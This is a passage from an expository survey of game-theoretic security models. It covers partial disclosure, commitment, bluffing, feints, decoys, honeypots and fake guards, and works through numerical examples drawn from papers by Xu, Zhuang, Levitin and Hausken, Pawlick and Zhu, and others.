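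### Revealing part of the draw

The four-mile announcement gives drivers only part of the information about the draw. In *Exploring Information Asymmetry in Two-Stage Security Games*, Xu, Rabinovich and colleagues (2015) designed schemes of this kind for a defender who can message the attacker after he has chosen a target but before he strikes. Their method comes from an economic model called Bayesian persuasion, in which a sender commits in advance to a rule for what she will say in each situation.

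In the main example, the number of flights can vary. With 20 identical flights there are nine marshals, so each flight has a marshal with probability 0.45. If the attacker attacks a flight without a marshal, he gains 1 and the defender loses 2. If the flight has a marshal, he loses 1 and the defender gains 1. If he doesn't attack, both get 0. When the attacker knows only the odds, he expects to gain 0.55 − 0.45 = 0.1 from attacking, so he attacks, and the defender's expected payoff is 0.45 − 2 × 0.55 = −0.65.

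Now let the captain make announcements under a published rule. If there is a marshal on board, the captain always says so. If there is none, the captain still announces one nine times in eleven and otherwise says nothing. The attacker, who has already boarded, reasons as follows:

- He hears an announcement with probability 0.45 + 0.55 × 9/11 = 0.9. It is true exactly half the time, so he expects to gain nothing and, with ties going the defender's way, gives up.
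- He hears nothing with probability 0.1. He then knows there is no marshal and attacks, and the defender loses 2.

Her expected payoff rises from −0.65 to −0.2 without another marshal, while the attacker's stays at 0.1. Xu and colleagues proved that the best such scheme never makes him better or worse off. All of her gain comes from avoiding attacks that were worth nothing to him and did her a lot of harm.

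Half of the announcements are false, and each false one is a deception when taken alone. But the attacker knows how often the announcements are false, so they don't mislead him about the odds. A colored light would work as well as a sentence about a marshal, because only the probabilities attached to the message matter.

When the attacker is inclined to attack, messages help the defender if a successful attack matters more to her, relative to a catch, than it does to him. In the example, she loses twice as much from a successful attack as she gains by catching him, while he gains as much from success as he loses by being caught. In a zero-sum game these ratios are the same for both players, and messages don't help. Xu and colleagues also found a reverse case, in which the defender cares more about catching the attacker than about the target. She then does best to lure in someone who would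 otherwise have stayed away.

In the model of Rabinovich and colleagues, the defender sends her message before the attacker chooses a target, and this changes what is worth revealing. A ranger can guard one of four pastures, two in the lowlands and two in the mountains. Each day two rhinos graze in the two pastures of one type, one in each, and only the ranger knows which type. She guards one of those two pastures at random. A poacher gains 2 if he kills a rhino, loses 1 if she catches him, and loses 0.5 if he finds no rhino. She loses 10 if he kills one.

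Suppose the rhinos choose the lowlands 55% of the time. If the ranger says nothing, the poacher tries a lowland pasture, expecting to gain 0.05, and the ranger's expected loss is 0.55 × 0.5 × 10 = 2.75. She can instead publicly name the lowlands on two in eleven of the days when the rhinos are there, which is 10% of all days, and give a stock reply on the rest. After the stock reply, the rhinos are equally likely to be in the lowlands or the mountains, so the poacher expects to gain nothing from a trip and stays home. When she names the lowlands, he goes there and kills a rhino half the time, so her expected loss falls to 0.1 × 0.5 × 10 = 0.5.

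These messages are about where the rhinos are, never directly about where the guard is. Rabinovich and colleagues proved that a defender who has no such outside information, and could reveal only her own draw of the guard schedule, does best to stay silent. An attacker who learns part of the draw before choosing a target can use it to avoid the guards, whereas the passenger in Xu and colleagues' model has already boarded and can no longer do so.

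*A Signaling Game Model for Moving Target Defense*, by Feng, Zheng and colleagues, appears to be an exception, but its result depends on an assumption about the cost of moving. The defender moves a valuable file among three computers and can gain by announcing something about where it went. If she stays silent, her best policy is to make every location equally likely, which costs her 2/3. With messages, she leaves the file in place half the time and reveals this on half of those occasions. An attack is then certain a quarter of the time, but she moves the file less, and her cost falls to 5/8. This gain depends on assuming that the cost of moving rises with the square of the probability of moving. When Feng and colleagues made the cost proportional to that probability, messages stopped helping. The squared cost fits a network that must reserve expensive capacity for frequent moves better than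 one that pays for each move.

In simulated games, Rabinovich and colleagues found that messages helped more when the defender had more private information and when the players' interests were less opposed. They estimate a gain of over 40% in at least half of all games, but that percentage depends on a constant they added to every payoff to keep the numbers positive.

### Making the odds believable

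Every scheme so far requires the defender to do something she would rather not do when the time comes. The warehouse owner must pay for a guard when nobody is coming, and the captain of an unguarded flight must sometimes stay silent. Xu and colleagues argue that the defender will keep to her rule because an attacker who stopped trusting the messages would ignore them. This is reasonable if the defender sends messages for years to attackers who share their experiences, but the argument is weak if each attacker comes once and knows nothing of what happened to the others.

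The standard remedy is for the attacker to watch the site, which is slow. Suppose the attacker in the one-site example ignores announcements, watches for ten nights, and takes the share of guarded nights as the odds of protection. If the defender guards 70% of nights, there is a 35% chance that he sees a guard on six nights or fewer and attacks. Her average cost is then 2.42, more than that of a permanent visible guard. She does best to guard about 87% of nights, at an average cost of 1.82. Commitment still saves her money, but much less than in the ideal case, where her average cost is 1.33.

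She therefore wants him to have more evidence about past nights. If each night's draw is independent, old rosters don't help him predict tonight's, so she can publish them. With 1,000 nights of records and a guard on 70% of nights, the chance that he underestimates the odds enough to attack falls to about 1%. He must also find the records credible. Rabinovich and colleagues have their ranger log her activity so that others can verify it afterwards, and suggest that public bodies with transparency duties are well placed to do the same.

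A defender can also remove her incentive to break her promise. If she pays a security firm in advance for 21 nights a month, dropping the guard saves her nothing. This commits her to the number of nights but not to choosing them at random. An attacker who had counted 21 guarded nights by the 27th would know that the rest of the month was safe for him. Bizzotto, Hinnosaar and Vigier (2022) study this kind of partial commitment. If a leader can commit to one of several non-overlapping ranges of actions, but not to a particular action within it, her payoff lies between what she would get with full commitment and with none.

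*Commitments with Ambiguity* (2024) extends the standard model so that the leader can commit to a set of possible odds instead of a single figure. For example, a defender might promise to guard "at least 70% of nights". This is easier to keep than a promise of an exact figure, and an attacker who assumes the minimum will still stay away.

More evidence about the past is useful only while tonight's draw stays secret. Most models assume that it does, but Xu, Jiang and colleagues, in *Security Games with Information Leakage*, consider attackers who observe part of the day's deployment. They regard such leaks as a significant practical concern. In the one-site example, an attacker who could always spot the guard's parked car would come only on unguarded nights. A defender who guarded 70% of nights would then pay 1.4 in wages and lose 1.5 to attacks, a total of 2.9, so hiring the guard every night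 would be better.

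## Models in which defenders hide weakness or bluff

An attacker who learns how a defender spreads her protection may work out why. If she doubles the guard at one warehouse, he may conclude that its lock is broken.

*Allocating Defensive Resources with Private Information about Vulnerability* (Powell, 2007) models a defender who divides her resources between two sites before an attacker chooses where to strike. Only she knows how vulnerable one of the sites is. Spending more on a vulnerable site lowers her expected loss if he attacks it, but may also reveal the weakness and so make an attack there more likely.

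### Treating weak and sturdy sites alike

Suppose a defender has two sites and would lose 10 from a successful attack on either. The attacker chooses the site where he is more likely to succeed. An attack on the second site succeeds with probability 0.5. The first site is weak with probability 0.2 and sturdy otherwise. An attack there succeeds with probability 0.8 if the site is weak and 0.4 if it is sturdy. A visible guard lowers these probabilities to 0.7 and 0.2.

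If the defender guards the first site only when it is weak, the guard reveals the weakness. The attacker then strikes there, and she expects to lose 7. If she never guards it, he knows only that the site has a 0.2 chance of being weak. An attack there succeeds with probability 0.8 if the site is weak and 0.4 if it isn't, so he puts his overall chance at 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.48. He attacks the second site instead, and she expects to lose 5. She therefore does better to leave the first site unguarded even when it is weak.

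If the first site were weak half the time, never posting a guard would fail because the attacker's estimate would be 0.6. Always posting one would work because it would lower his estimate to 0.45. The defender would pay for a guard even when the site was sturdy, so that seeing a guard would not tell the attacker whether the site was weak.

Both policies are examples of pooling. Powell found that the defender generally pools when more vulnerable sites are at least as hard to protect on the margin, meaning that an extra dollar reduces the chance of a successful attack there by no more than it would at a sturdier site. In the example, the guard lowers the attacker's chance of success by 0.1 at a weak site and by 0.2 at a sturdy one. If more vulnerable sites are easier to protect on the margin, the defender may do better to protect them openly. For instance, if the guard cut the chance of success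 at the weak site from 0.8 to 0.3, the attacker would prefer the second site even after learning of the weakness, so the defender would have no reason to hide it.

A broken lock probably belongs in the second category because replacing it is cheap and removes most of the danger. A few more guards, by contrast, barely reduce the weakness of a building with a glass front. Pooling also requires that the attacker has no other way to find the weakness, so it does little to protect a computer network that he can scan from home.

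### Two periods and three signals

Powell's defender can hide a weakness only through how she allocates her resources. In the two-period model of Zhuang and colleagues, she can also keep silent or lie about what she has bought. The game runs as follows:

1. Chance makes the defender weak, with probability 0.9, or strong. Only she learns which.
2. She buys either patrols or capital defenses, and then claims to have bought patrols, claims to have bought capital defenses, or says nothing. A true claim is free, silence costs 1 and a false claim costs 2.
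3. The attacker hears the signal, updates his belief about her type, and decides whether to pay the cost of an attack.
4. If he attacks, he learns from the result and updates his belief again.
5. In the second period he first sees what she really bought in the first, and then they play steps 2 and 3 again.

An attack succeeds with probability *a*/(*a* + *e*), where *a* is 1 if the attacker attacks and 0 otherwise, and *e* is the effective defense. Capital defenses provide an *e* of 1 when new and add 0.5 in the next period. Patrols provide 2 for a weak defender and 4 for a strong one, but nothing in the next period. An attack succeeds one time in three against a weak defender's patrols, one time in five against a strong defender's, and half the time against new capital defenses. The attacker gains 20 from a successful attack, and the defender loses 20. Both players discount second-period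 payoffs by 10%.

With these numbers both types buy patrols, so the secret is how well the patrols work. The attacker's expected gain in one period, after paying for the attack, depends on what he believes:

| Cost of attacking | Defender known to be weak | Defender known to be strong | Type unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.67 | 2 | 4.4 |
| 4 | 2.67 | 0 | 2.4 |
| 6 | 0.67 | −2 | 0.4 |
| 8 | −1.33 | −4 | −1.6 |

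The attacker always attacks if an attack costs him 2 and never attacks if it costs him 8, whatever the defender reports. Neither type of defender then has any reason to pay for a signal, and both report their patrols truthfully.

### Silence as a sign of strength

When the cost is 4, the weak defender reports her patrols and the strong one says nothing. The attacker attacks both in the first period but leaves the strong one alone in the second. By staying silent, the strong defender loses 1 in the first period and avoids an expected loss of 4 in the second, so silence is worthwhile if she values the second period at more than a quarter of the first. Zhuang and colleagues likewise found that the defender stopped keeping silent if she cared little enough about the future.

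This result is fragile. An attack costs 4, which is exactly what the attacker expects to gain from attacking a strong defender, so he is indifferent, and in equilibrium he attacks her in the first period but not the second. If the cost were 3.9, he would attack her in both periods, and she would gain nothing by staying silent. If it were 4.1, he would not attack a silent defender even in the first period, so the weak type would also stay silent.

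Even at exactly 4, the weak type has a reason to copy the strong type. She expects to lose 12.7 over the two periods if she is truthful, but only 7.7 if she keeps silent and the attacker believes she is strong. The solution method misses this incentive because it recalculates the attacker's belief whenever a type changes her signal, as if he could tell that the weak type had started imitating the strong one.

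At a cost of 6 the temptation is out in the open, and no equilibrium in fixed choices exists. Zhuang and colleagues give a mixed one for the first period. The strong type always keeps silent, and the weak type does so one time in three. Of all defenders, 0.9 × 1/3 = 30% are weak and silent and 10% are strong and silent, so the attacker thinks a silent defender is weak with probability 0.3/0.4 = 0.75. He then expects to gain

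0.75 × 20/3 + 0.25 × 20/5 − 6 = 5 + 1 − 6 = 0

and is willing to randomize. The weak type loses 6.67 if she tells the truth, since he always attacks her. If he attacks a silent defender with probability *q*, she loses 1 + 6.67*q* by keeping silent. The two are equal when *q* is 17/20. (The text of the paper gives his chance of staying away as 13/20, a misprint for 3/20.)

These probabilities balance only in the first period. In that period the strong type loses 1 + 0.85 × 4 = 4.4 by keeping silent and would lose 4 by telling the truth. She benefits from silence later, because an attacker who fails against a silent defender becomes less confident that she is weak and does not try again. But the weak type benefits from this too. Over both periods she expects to lose 12.7 if she tells the truth and at most 9.3 if she keeps silent, so she would want to imitate the strong type more often than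 one time in three.

The attacker has no natural reason to take silence as a sign of strength. Both types have bought patrols, and they can report what they bought but not how well it works, so the attacker can't use a true report to tell them apart. Silence distinguishes them only because the strong type stays silent and the weak type does not always do so. A signal of strength is more dependable if it is easier for the strong type to send or worth more to them. Here silence is equally easy for both types, and avoiding an attack is worth 6.67 to the weak type and only 4 to the strong. An independent test that weak patrols would fail would be a better signal, but the model doesn't include one.

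In Guo and colleagues' model, a strong police station uses secrecy to look weaker than it is. The attacker always attacks something, so the station gains by drawing him toward a district it has covered. In Zhuang and colleagues' model, the attacker can choose not to attack, so a strong defender wants him to know she is strong.

Hiding the value of a target works much like hiding the quality of its defenses. In another of their examples, 90% of defenders own an asset worth 10, the rest own one worth 20, and an attack on patrols succeeds with probability 0.4. At an attack cost of 4, owners of the less valuable asset keep silent to show that they are not worth a second attack. They do so even though the attacker would only break even against patrols guarding that asset, since 0.4 × 10 is exactly 4. At a cost of 6, everyone truthfully reports patrols and nobody is attacked. The attacker would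 gain 2 by attacking a known owner of the more valuable asset, but his expected prize from an unknown owner is only 4.4, less than the attack costs. Owners of the more valuable asset can therefore hide among the others without incurring the cost of secrecy.

### A bluff that works on a rational attacker

Zhuang and colleagues found outright deception when the defender's private information was about her costs. In this version, all defenders' patrols are equally good, with an *e* of 2, but one defender in ten, the high-cost type, has an extra cost of 4 for using them, perhaps because her constituents dislike patrols.

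Suppose an attack costs the attacker 8. He expects to gain 6.67 from attacking a defender with patrols and 10 from attacking one with new capital defenses, so only patrols would deter him. Low-cost defenders buy patrols and say so. The high-cost type buys capital defenses but claims to have patrols. Lying costs her 2, whereas real patrols would cost her 4, and admitting to capital defenses would bring an attack and an expected loss of 10.

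The attacker knows that one in ten of these claims is false. When he hears one, he expects to gain 0.9 × 6.67 + 0.1 × 10 = 7 from attacking, which is less than the attack's cost of 8, so he is deterred even though he is right about the odds. The bluff works only because enough other defenders make the claim honestly. If more than 40% of the claims were false, he would attack every defender who made one.

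In the second period the attacker sees that the defender bought capital defenses and recognizes her type. She no longer needs to bluff, because a second investment, added to what remains of the first, brings *e* to 1.5. An attack would then gain him 8 and cost him 8, and he refrains, although this result again depends on how he breaks a tie. The bluff has protected her while she built a real defense, which may be its most practical use.

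Bluffing deters the attacker by a smaller margin when an attack costs 6. Both types of defender buy capital defenses in the first period and are attacked. In the second, the low-cost type adds patrols and the high-cost type pretends to. The attacker's expected gain before costs is 5.94, so he stays away, but he would attack if more than one in eight claims of added patrols were false.

A bluff in this version can last only one period because the attacker compares the defender's claim with what she really bought. Zhuang and colleagues therefore also studied an attacker who learns neither her past defenses nor the results of past attacks. At an attack cost of 9, the high-cost type of defender then claims in both periods to have patrols. After buying capital defenses twice, she could safely admit it if the attacker understood her position, since an attack would gain him 8 and cost him 9. She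 lies because his equilibrium strategy is to attack any defender who admits to capital defenses in the second period. No defender admits this in equilibrium, so the strategy never leads him to make a losing attack.

### How far the examples can be trusted

These examples show that secrecy and deception can benefit the defender even when truthful disclosure costs nothing and the attacker is rational. An earlier one-period model by Zhuang and Bier led to the same conclusion, and both results depend on the defender having private information. Without it, Zhuang and Bier's results favor truthful disclosure, consistent with the argument for visible defenses.

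These results show much less about how often deception benefits the defender. Zhuang and colleagues could not solve the general model and instead worked through numerical cases with parameters they chose. Apart from the mixed equilibrium at a cost of 6, they considered only defenders who always send the same signal in the same situation. When a game had several equilibria, they kept those with the highest combined payoff for all players, including the attacker, though they concede that enemies have no reason to cooperate in this way. This rule matters because the two sides may not end up in the equilibrium the defender prefers.

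They also ran an extensive computer search for equilibria with secrecy or deception in cases where the defender's secret concerned only later payoffs, such as how much of her capital defenses would last, and found none. Overall, they describe such equilibria as rare and hard to obtain compared with how often people hide and lie in practice. They expect allowing random signals would produce more of them. They also suspect the models assume too much rationality, in which case some real bluffs work because attackers believe them.

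### Attackers who believe what they hear

*Lying for Strategic Advantage* (Crawford 2003) models deception like that before the D-Day landings, when the Allies feigned an attack at Calais and landed in Normandy. The messages take no resources to send, so a fully rational enemy would normally ignore them. Crawford adds players of limited rationality, some of whom take messages at face value, and rational players who know that such players exist. In some leading cases, rational players then lie and exploit the credulous players without fooling each other.

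In the guarded-site example, a guard costs 2 and cuts a burglar's chance of success from 0.5 to 0.2. Suppose burglars cannot see whether there is a guard, but the owner puts up a free sign that says one is on duty. Rational burglars ignore the sign because she would put it up with or without a guard, but some burglars believe it and stay away. The outcome depends heavily on how many believe it.

If no more than a third of burglars are believers, the sign gains her nothing. With fewer burglars coming, she would be tempted to drop the guard, so the rational burglars come more often until attempts are back to two nights in three. Her expected loss is then 3.33 a night, the same as without the sign.

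If more than a third of burglars believe the sign, too few rational burglars remain to make a guard worth hiring. She stops hiring one and loses 5 on every night when a rational burglar comes. If half of all burglars believe the sign, her expected loss is 2.5 a night, which is less than with an unannounced guard but more than the 2 that a permanent visible guard costs. The bluff is cheaper than the visible guard only if more than 60% of burglars believe it, and cheaper than a credible announcement of the odds, which costs 1.33 a night, only if more than 73% do.

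Owners may easily overestimate that share. If they see few burglaries, they may credit the sign even if burglars were never interested in the site.

### Feints that cost something

Allied deception before D-Day took substantial resources. According to *Feints* (Hendricks and McAfee, 2006), the Allies invented an army group under General Patton, with plywood aircraft, inflatable tanks and a large volume of coded radio traffic. They dropped two bombs on Calais for every one on Normandy even after the landings began, and nineteen German divisions stayed at Calais.

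In Hendricks and McAfee's model, the attacker is the deceiver. He splits his resources between two places, one of which matters more to him. The defender sees an imperfect signal of which place is getting more, then divides her own resources. Whatever he sends to the less important place is mostly wasted except as a distraction. This waste limits how much he can deceive her, so she is right to give the signal some weight.

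How the attacker feints depends on how much the defender's signal reveals. If the signal is noisy, he always makes a small feint and keeps most of his resources for the real attack. If the signal is revealing, small feints accomplish little, and a large one would fail if he made it every time, because she would learn to expect the attack where the signal didn't point. So he randomizes between putting everything into the real target and putting more than half into the feint.

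In this model, giving the defender better intelligence can help the attacker. When her signal is noisy, making it more revealing generally hurts him. When it is already revealing, making it more so helps him, because he then needs fewer resources for a convincing feint. By the same reasoning, a defender who wants to bluff can more easily mislead attackers who watch closely with a convincing display, but only if she does not stage it so often that they expect it.

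### Deceiving an opponent who learns

Attackers can also deceive a defender who studies their past behavior. *Deception in Finitely Repeated Security Games* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2019) models an attacker and a defender who meet two or three times. The defender doesn't know the attacker's type, which determines how much he values each target, and tries to infer it from his attacks. He can mislead her by attacking a target that is not his best choice in one round so that she will leave a better one exposed later.

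Nguyen and colleagues computed equilibria for games with random payoffs. The attacker lied most when the defender began uncertain about his type, since lying does little to change the beliefs of a nearly certain defender. He lied more when there were more targets, and less when she had almost enough guards to cover them all. He was somewhat more likely to lie in the first round of a three-round game than of a two-round game, because he had more rounds left in which to benefit.

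In a comparison of two defenders facing the same sort of deceptive attacker, the one who took every attack at face value suffered large losses, while the one who allowed for deception lost much less. A defender who bluffs should likewise expect her opponents to allow for bluffing, which will reduce her gains but need not eliminate them.

A defender's commitment can remove the attacker's incentive to deceive. Nguyen and colleagues studied a game with two targets, two attacker types and one guard, in which the defender announces her odds of guarding each target before each attack. They proved that the game has an equilibrium in which the attacker takes his best target every time. They did not extend the proof to larger games.

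### How bluffs wear out

A successful bluff goes undetected, at least for a while, because it deters the attacks that would reveal the weak defense. Attackers who try anyway and people who see the actual defenses can still expose it.

Suppose that the sign at the guarded site is either true every night or false every night, and a burglar thinks it 80% likely to be true. He expects to lose 0.4 by attacking and stays home. Then he hears that somebody else has broken in successfully. Success has probability 0.2 if there is a guard and 0.5 if there is not, so his belief in the guard falls to

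(0.8 × 0.2) ÷ (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.16 ÷ 0.26 ≈ 0.62

and an attack is now worth 0.15 to him. One reported burglary has been enough to break the bluff. It would damage an honest owner just as much, because her guard lets through one attack in five. An honest owner, however, can respond by letting people see the guard.

Zhuang and colleagues suggest that deception might help a defender in the short term and damage her credibility later, but leave this for future research. A rough calculation shows when the later loss would outweigh the saving. Suppose burglars trust the owner's sign, so she pays 2 a night for the guard and has no break-ins. Skipping the guard for one night saves her 2. If somebody finds out, burglars will ignore her signs from then on, and each later night will cost her 3.33, or 1.33 more than before. With a 5% chance of discovery, one night's bluff costs her an expected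 0.05 × 1.33 = 0.067 for each remaining night. She therefore has reason to stay honest only while more than 30 nights remain.

Her honesty so far is therefore weak evidence about what she will do near the end. In slides on lying for strategic advantage, Crawford (2001) describes a similar figure from earlier work by the economist Joel Sobel, an "enemy" who builds a reputation for telling the truth and then exploits it. A burglar who knows when the owner's lease ends should trust the sign less as that date approaches.

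## Models of false targets and fake guards

The bluffs discussed so far concern the strength of a known target. A defender can also build decoys so that the attacker does not know which target is worth attacking. Decoys use money that could have paid for protection, so the defender has to decide how many to build.

### One real object among decoys

*False targets efficiency in defense strategy* (Levitin and Hausken, 2009) models a defender with a single object that an attacker wants to destroy. The defender divides her budget between protecting the object and building *H* decoys, and the attacker chooses how many objects to attack. He knows how many decoys there are but cannot tell them from the real object. The decoys therefore work only by hiding which object is real, without misleading him about the odds. Her protection must also be hidden, or it would reveal the real object.

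Xiao and Peng (2018), in *Trade-Off Between Redundancy, Protection, and Imperfect False Targets in Defending Parallel Systems*, set out the formula that models of this kind use for the result of an attack. If he directs effort *T* at the real object and she has spent effort *t* on protecting it, the attack succeeds with probability

*Tᵐ* / (*Tᵐ* + *tᵐ*)

The exponent *m* determines how much effort affects the outcome. If *m* is 0, every attack succeeds half the time, whatever either side spends. If *m* is very large, the side that spends more at the object almost always wins.

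Suppose both budgets are 10, a decoy costs 1 and *m* is 1. A defender with *H* decoys has 10 − *H* left for protection. If the attacker spreads his effort evenly over all *H* + 1 objects, his attack on the real one succeeds with probability 10 / [10 + (*H* + 1)(10 − *H*)].

| Decoys | Protection of the real object | Attacking effort per object | Chance that the real object falls |
|---|---|---|---|
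| 0 | 10 | 10 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 9 | 5 | 0.36 |
| 2 | 8 | 3.33 | 0.29 |
| 4 | 6 | 2 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 5 | 1.67 | 0.25 |
| 7 | 3 | 1.25 | 0.29 |
| 9 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.91 | 1.00 |

The first decoy halves the effort the attacker can direct at the real object and reduces the defender's protection by only a tenth. Each later decoy reduces the attacker's effort by less and takes a larger share of the defender's remaining protection. Four or five decoys are best, and with nine the defender is no safer than with none.

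### Why the attacker spreads his effort

He could instead pick a few objects and hit them harder. Wu, Yan and colleagues (2020), in *Risk-attitude-based defense strategy considering proactive strike, preventive strike and imperfect false targets*, calculate his chance as the probability that the real object is among the *Q* he attacks, multiplied by the probability that the attack on it succeeds. With the budgets above, this is

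*Q*/(*H* + 1) × 10ᵐ / [10ᵐ + (*Qt*)ᵐ]

When *m* is 1, the attacker's probability of destroying the real object always rises with *Q*, the number of objects he attacks. Against four decoys, for example, the probability is 0.125 if he attacks one object at random, 0.18 if he attacks two, and 0.25 if he attacks all five. This is because effort has diminishing returns at each object. Ten units aimed at the real object would destroy it with probability 0.625, and five units would still do so with probability 0.45, so he gains by splitting the ten units between two objects.

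When *m* is 2, a thinly spread attack is too weak. Against four decoys, the attacker does best to attack two objects, which gives him a 0.16 chance of success, compared with 0.15 for attacking one and 0.10 for attacking all five. Four decoys therefore help the defender more, cutting her risk from 0.50 to 0.16 instead of 0.25.

If *m* is extremely large, the attacker succeeds whenever he outspends the defender at the real object. With five decoys, she spends 5 on protecting it. He can exceed that at one of the six objects or match it at two, and because a match gives him an even chance, his chance of success is one in six either way. A sixth decoy would reduce her protection to 4, which he could exceed at two objects at once, and his chance would rise to two in seven. She therefore has to be more careful about buying too many decoys when effort is decisive.

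The advice depends on *m*, which is hard to know. Wu and colleagues report that modelers commonly derive it from the history of warfare, which is a poor guide to, say, attacks on a computer network.

### Attackers who can recognize decoys

In practice, decoys are rarely perfect. Wu and colleagues point out that a dummy missile site may look much like a real one but usually has a different spectrum, so experts who study satellite pictures may be able to tell that it is false. The defender may also reveal the real site by firing a missile from it, since an enemy who traces the launch then knows which site to hit.

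Xiao and Peng let the attacker recognize each decoy independently with probability *d*. In their numerical examples, the best number of decoys falls as *d* rises. The same happens in the example with budgets of 10 and *m* equal to 1:

- **If he recognizes half the decoys**, four are still best, but they reduce the risk only from 0.50 to 0.38.
- **If he recognizes 80%**, two are best and reduce it only to 0.49. Four would be slightly worse than none.
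- **If he recognizes more than about 84%**, she should not buy any.

Xiao and Peng also let the defender buy spare copies of the real object. In their examples, a defender facing a richer attacker buys more decoys and fewer spares, while a richer defender generally buys fewer decoys and more spares.

Xiao and Peng's review of earlier work includes models in which the attacker spends part of his budget on intelligence and the defender spends part of hers on counterintelligence. With four decoys and *m* equal to 1, he destroys the real object with probability 0.25 if he attacks blindly. If he could spend *x* to learn which object was real, he would have 10 − *x* left to use against her protection of 6, giving him a chance of (10 − *x*)/(16 − *x*). This is better than attacking blindly as long as *x* is below 8, so he would spend up to four-fifths of his budget on finding out. If finding out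 cost him less than 4, his chance would exceed 0.50, and she would have done better to build no decoys and spend everything on protection.

### Whether to protect the decoys

An attacker can also find the real object by attacking twice. In *Is it wise to protect false targets?* (Levitin and Hausken, 2011), the attacker first hits many objects with minimal effort, since decoys are much easier to destroy than the real object, and then uses the rest of his budget on the objects that survive.

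This is very effective against four unprotected decoys. If *m* is 1 and any effort at all destroys an unprotected decoy, a negligible first attack clears all four. The attacker then has almost 10 units to use against a protection of 6, so he destroys the real object with a probability of about 0.62 instead of 0.25. If the defender moves 2 of those 6 units to the decoys, giving each 0.5, the real object is weaker, but the attacker has to use about half his resources on the first attack, and some decoys will probably survive it. His best chance of destroying the real object falls to about 0.50.

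Levitin and Hausken found that protecting decoys can make the double attack ineffective when there are few decoys and *m* is low. In *Is it wise to leave some false targets unprotected?*, Levitin and Hausken (2013) found that protecting only some decoys can benefit the defender when decoys are cheap, her budget is small, *m* is high and the attacker often misjudges which objects he has destroyed.

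### Honeypots and disguised computers

In computer networks, a decoy is often called a honeypot. Legitimate users have no reason to use it, so any activity on it suggests an intruder, and the defender can study his methods. She therefore gains information when he attacks a honeypot, whereas the decoys above only wasted his effort.

*Deception by Design* (Pawlick and Zhu, 2015) models the use of honeypots as a signaling game. Each system in a network is either real or a honeypot, and the attacker knows the proportion of each. The defender chooses how each system looks. She can make a honeypot look real, or make a real system look like a honeypot to deter the attacker. The attacker sees how a system looks, then attacks or withdraws.

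In one example, the attacker gains 15 by attacking a real system and loses 22 by attacking a honeypot. The defender loses 10 if he attacks a real system, gains 1 if he leaves a real system alone, and gains 5 if he attacks a honeypot. If she labeled the systems truthfully, he would attack only the real ones, so no separating equilibrium exists. In a pooling equilibrium, she makes every system look real or makes every system look like a honeypot. Both have the same result, because he ignores appearance and decides based on the proportions of real systems and honeypots.

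If *h* is the share of honeypots, the attacker will attack when 15(1 − *h*) exceeds 22*h*, or when *h* is below 15/37, about 41%. The defender wants as few honeypots as will deter him, because each real system left alone is worth 1 to her. But she has good reason to leave a margin. With 41% honeypots, an attacker who attacked anyway would lose only 0.17 per system on average, while her payoff would fall from 0.59 to −3.85. Pawlick and Zhu warn that a malicious attacker might accept such a small loss to do so much harm. Raising the share to 50% would lower her payoff by only 0.09 per system if he stayed away, and would raise his average loss from attacking to 3.5.

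### When deception leaks evidence

Attackers have tools for finding honeypots. Many honeypots run on virtual machines, which carry out certain instructions more slowly than physical ones, so an attacker can look for honeypots by timing those instructions. Such tests miss some honeypots and mistake some real systems for honeypots. Pawlick and Zhu therefore add a detector to their model that raises an alarm with one probability when a system is disguised and with a lower probability when it is not. Both players know these probabilities.

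Pawlick, Colbert and Zhu (2018), in *Modeling and Analysis of Leaky Deception using Signaling Games with Evidence*, solve this game in general. With the same payoffs for the attacker, their formulas give these limits:

| Alarm rate for disguised systems | Alarm rate for undisguised systems | Attacks everything if honeypots are below | Attacks nothing if honeypots are above |
|---|---|---|---|
| No detector | No detector | 41% | 41% |
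| 80% | 50% | 30% | 52% |
| 90% | 30% | 19% | 67% |

Full deterrence takes more honeypots when the attacker has a better detector. Between the two limits, both players randomize and the alarm influences what the attacker does. For instance, when 28% of the systems are honeypots and the attacker has the better detector, the defender makes 53% of the honeypots look active, like real systems, makes 9% of the real systems look idle, and leaves the rest undisguised.

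An attacker's detector usually hurts a defender who has enough honeypots to deter an attacker with no detector. If half of her systems are honeypots, the weaker detector in the table lowers her payoff from 0.5 to about −1.9. But a detector can help a defender who has too few honeypots. With 35% honeypots, an attacker without a detector attacks everything, and her payoff is −4.75. With the weaker detector, he attacks 62% of the real systems and 38% of the honeypots, and her payoff rises to about −3.1. He gains because he avoids many honeypots, and she gains because he mistakes some real systems for honeypots and doesn't attack them.

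Pawlick and colleagues conclude that defenders should not always try to eliminate leaks. The advice makes sense only for a defender who cannot afford more honeypots. In the example, a defender who could raise the share of honeypots from 35% to 53% would completely deter the attacker with the weaker detector.

The kind of mistake a detector makes also affects how honest the defender is. Pawlick and colleagues proved that, when both errors cost the attacker the same, detectors tuned to catch most disguises lead her to show systems as they are at least half the time. Detectors tuned to avoid false alarms lead her to disguise them at least half the time, because she is more likely to get away with it. (The result covers only cases in which the game has a single equilibrium.)

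The defender also has to decide whether a decoy should wear an attacker out or deter him, two aims that *Make the Adversary Spend More* (2026) distinguishes. To wear him out, the decoy must stay convincing so that he keeps putting resources into a worthless target. To deter him, she can let him doubt that anything he reaches is real, until an attack no longer seems worthwhile. A leak that makes the decoy less convincing may therefore help deter him, even though it spoils a plan to wear him out.

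### Fake guards

The usual decoy is a fake target, whereas a dummy camera is fake protection for a real one. In *Optimal Deceptive Strategies in Security Games*, Yin, An and colleagues study a defender with real guards, fake ones such as mock cameras, and secret ones such as hidden cameras. The attacker watches for a long time and then attacks the target that seems best to him. He sometimes recognizes a fake or spots a secret guard, but otherwise he assumes that anything that looks like a guard is real.

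They proved that the defender should never put a fake guard at the target the attacker is going to attack, because it would stop nothing there. Fakes should go at the other targets, to steer the attacker toward the real guard. Suppose there are two identical sites, A and B, and one real guard, who stops any attack on the site where he is posted. The defender loses 10 if an attack succeeds. Without fakes, the guard spends half the nights at each site, and the defender expects to lose 5.

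Suppose she now has a dummy that fools the attacker 80% of the time. Five nights in six, she sends the guard to B and puts the dummy at A. On the remaining night, the guard is at A and B is empty. B looks guarded 5/6 of the time, and A looks guarded 1/6 + 0.8 × 5/6 = 5/6 of the time, so the sites seem equally good to him. She expects to lose only 10 × 1/6 ≈ 1.7 if he chooses B, but 8.3 if he chooses A. Yin and colleagues assume he breaks ties in her favor, but a real defender would want to make B look slightly less guarded.

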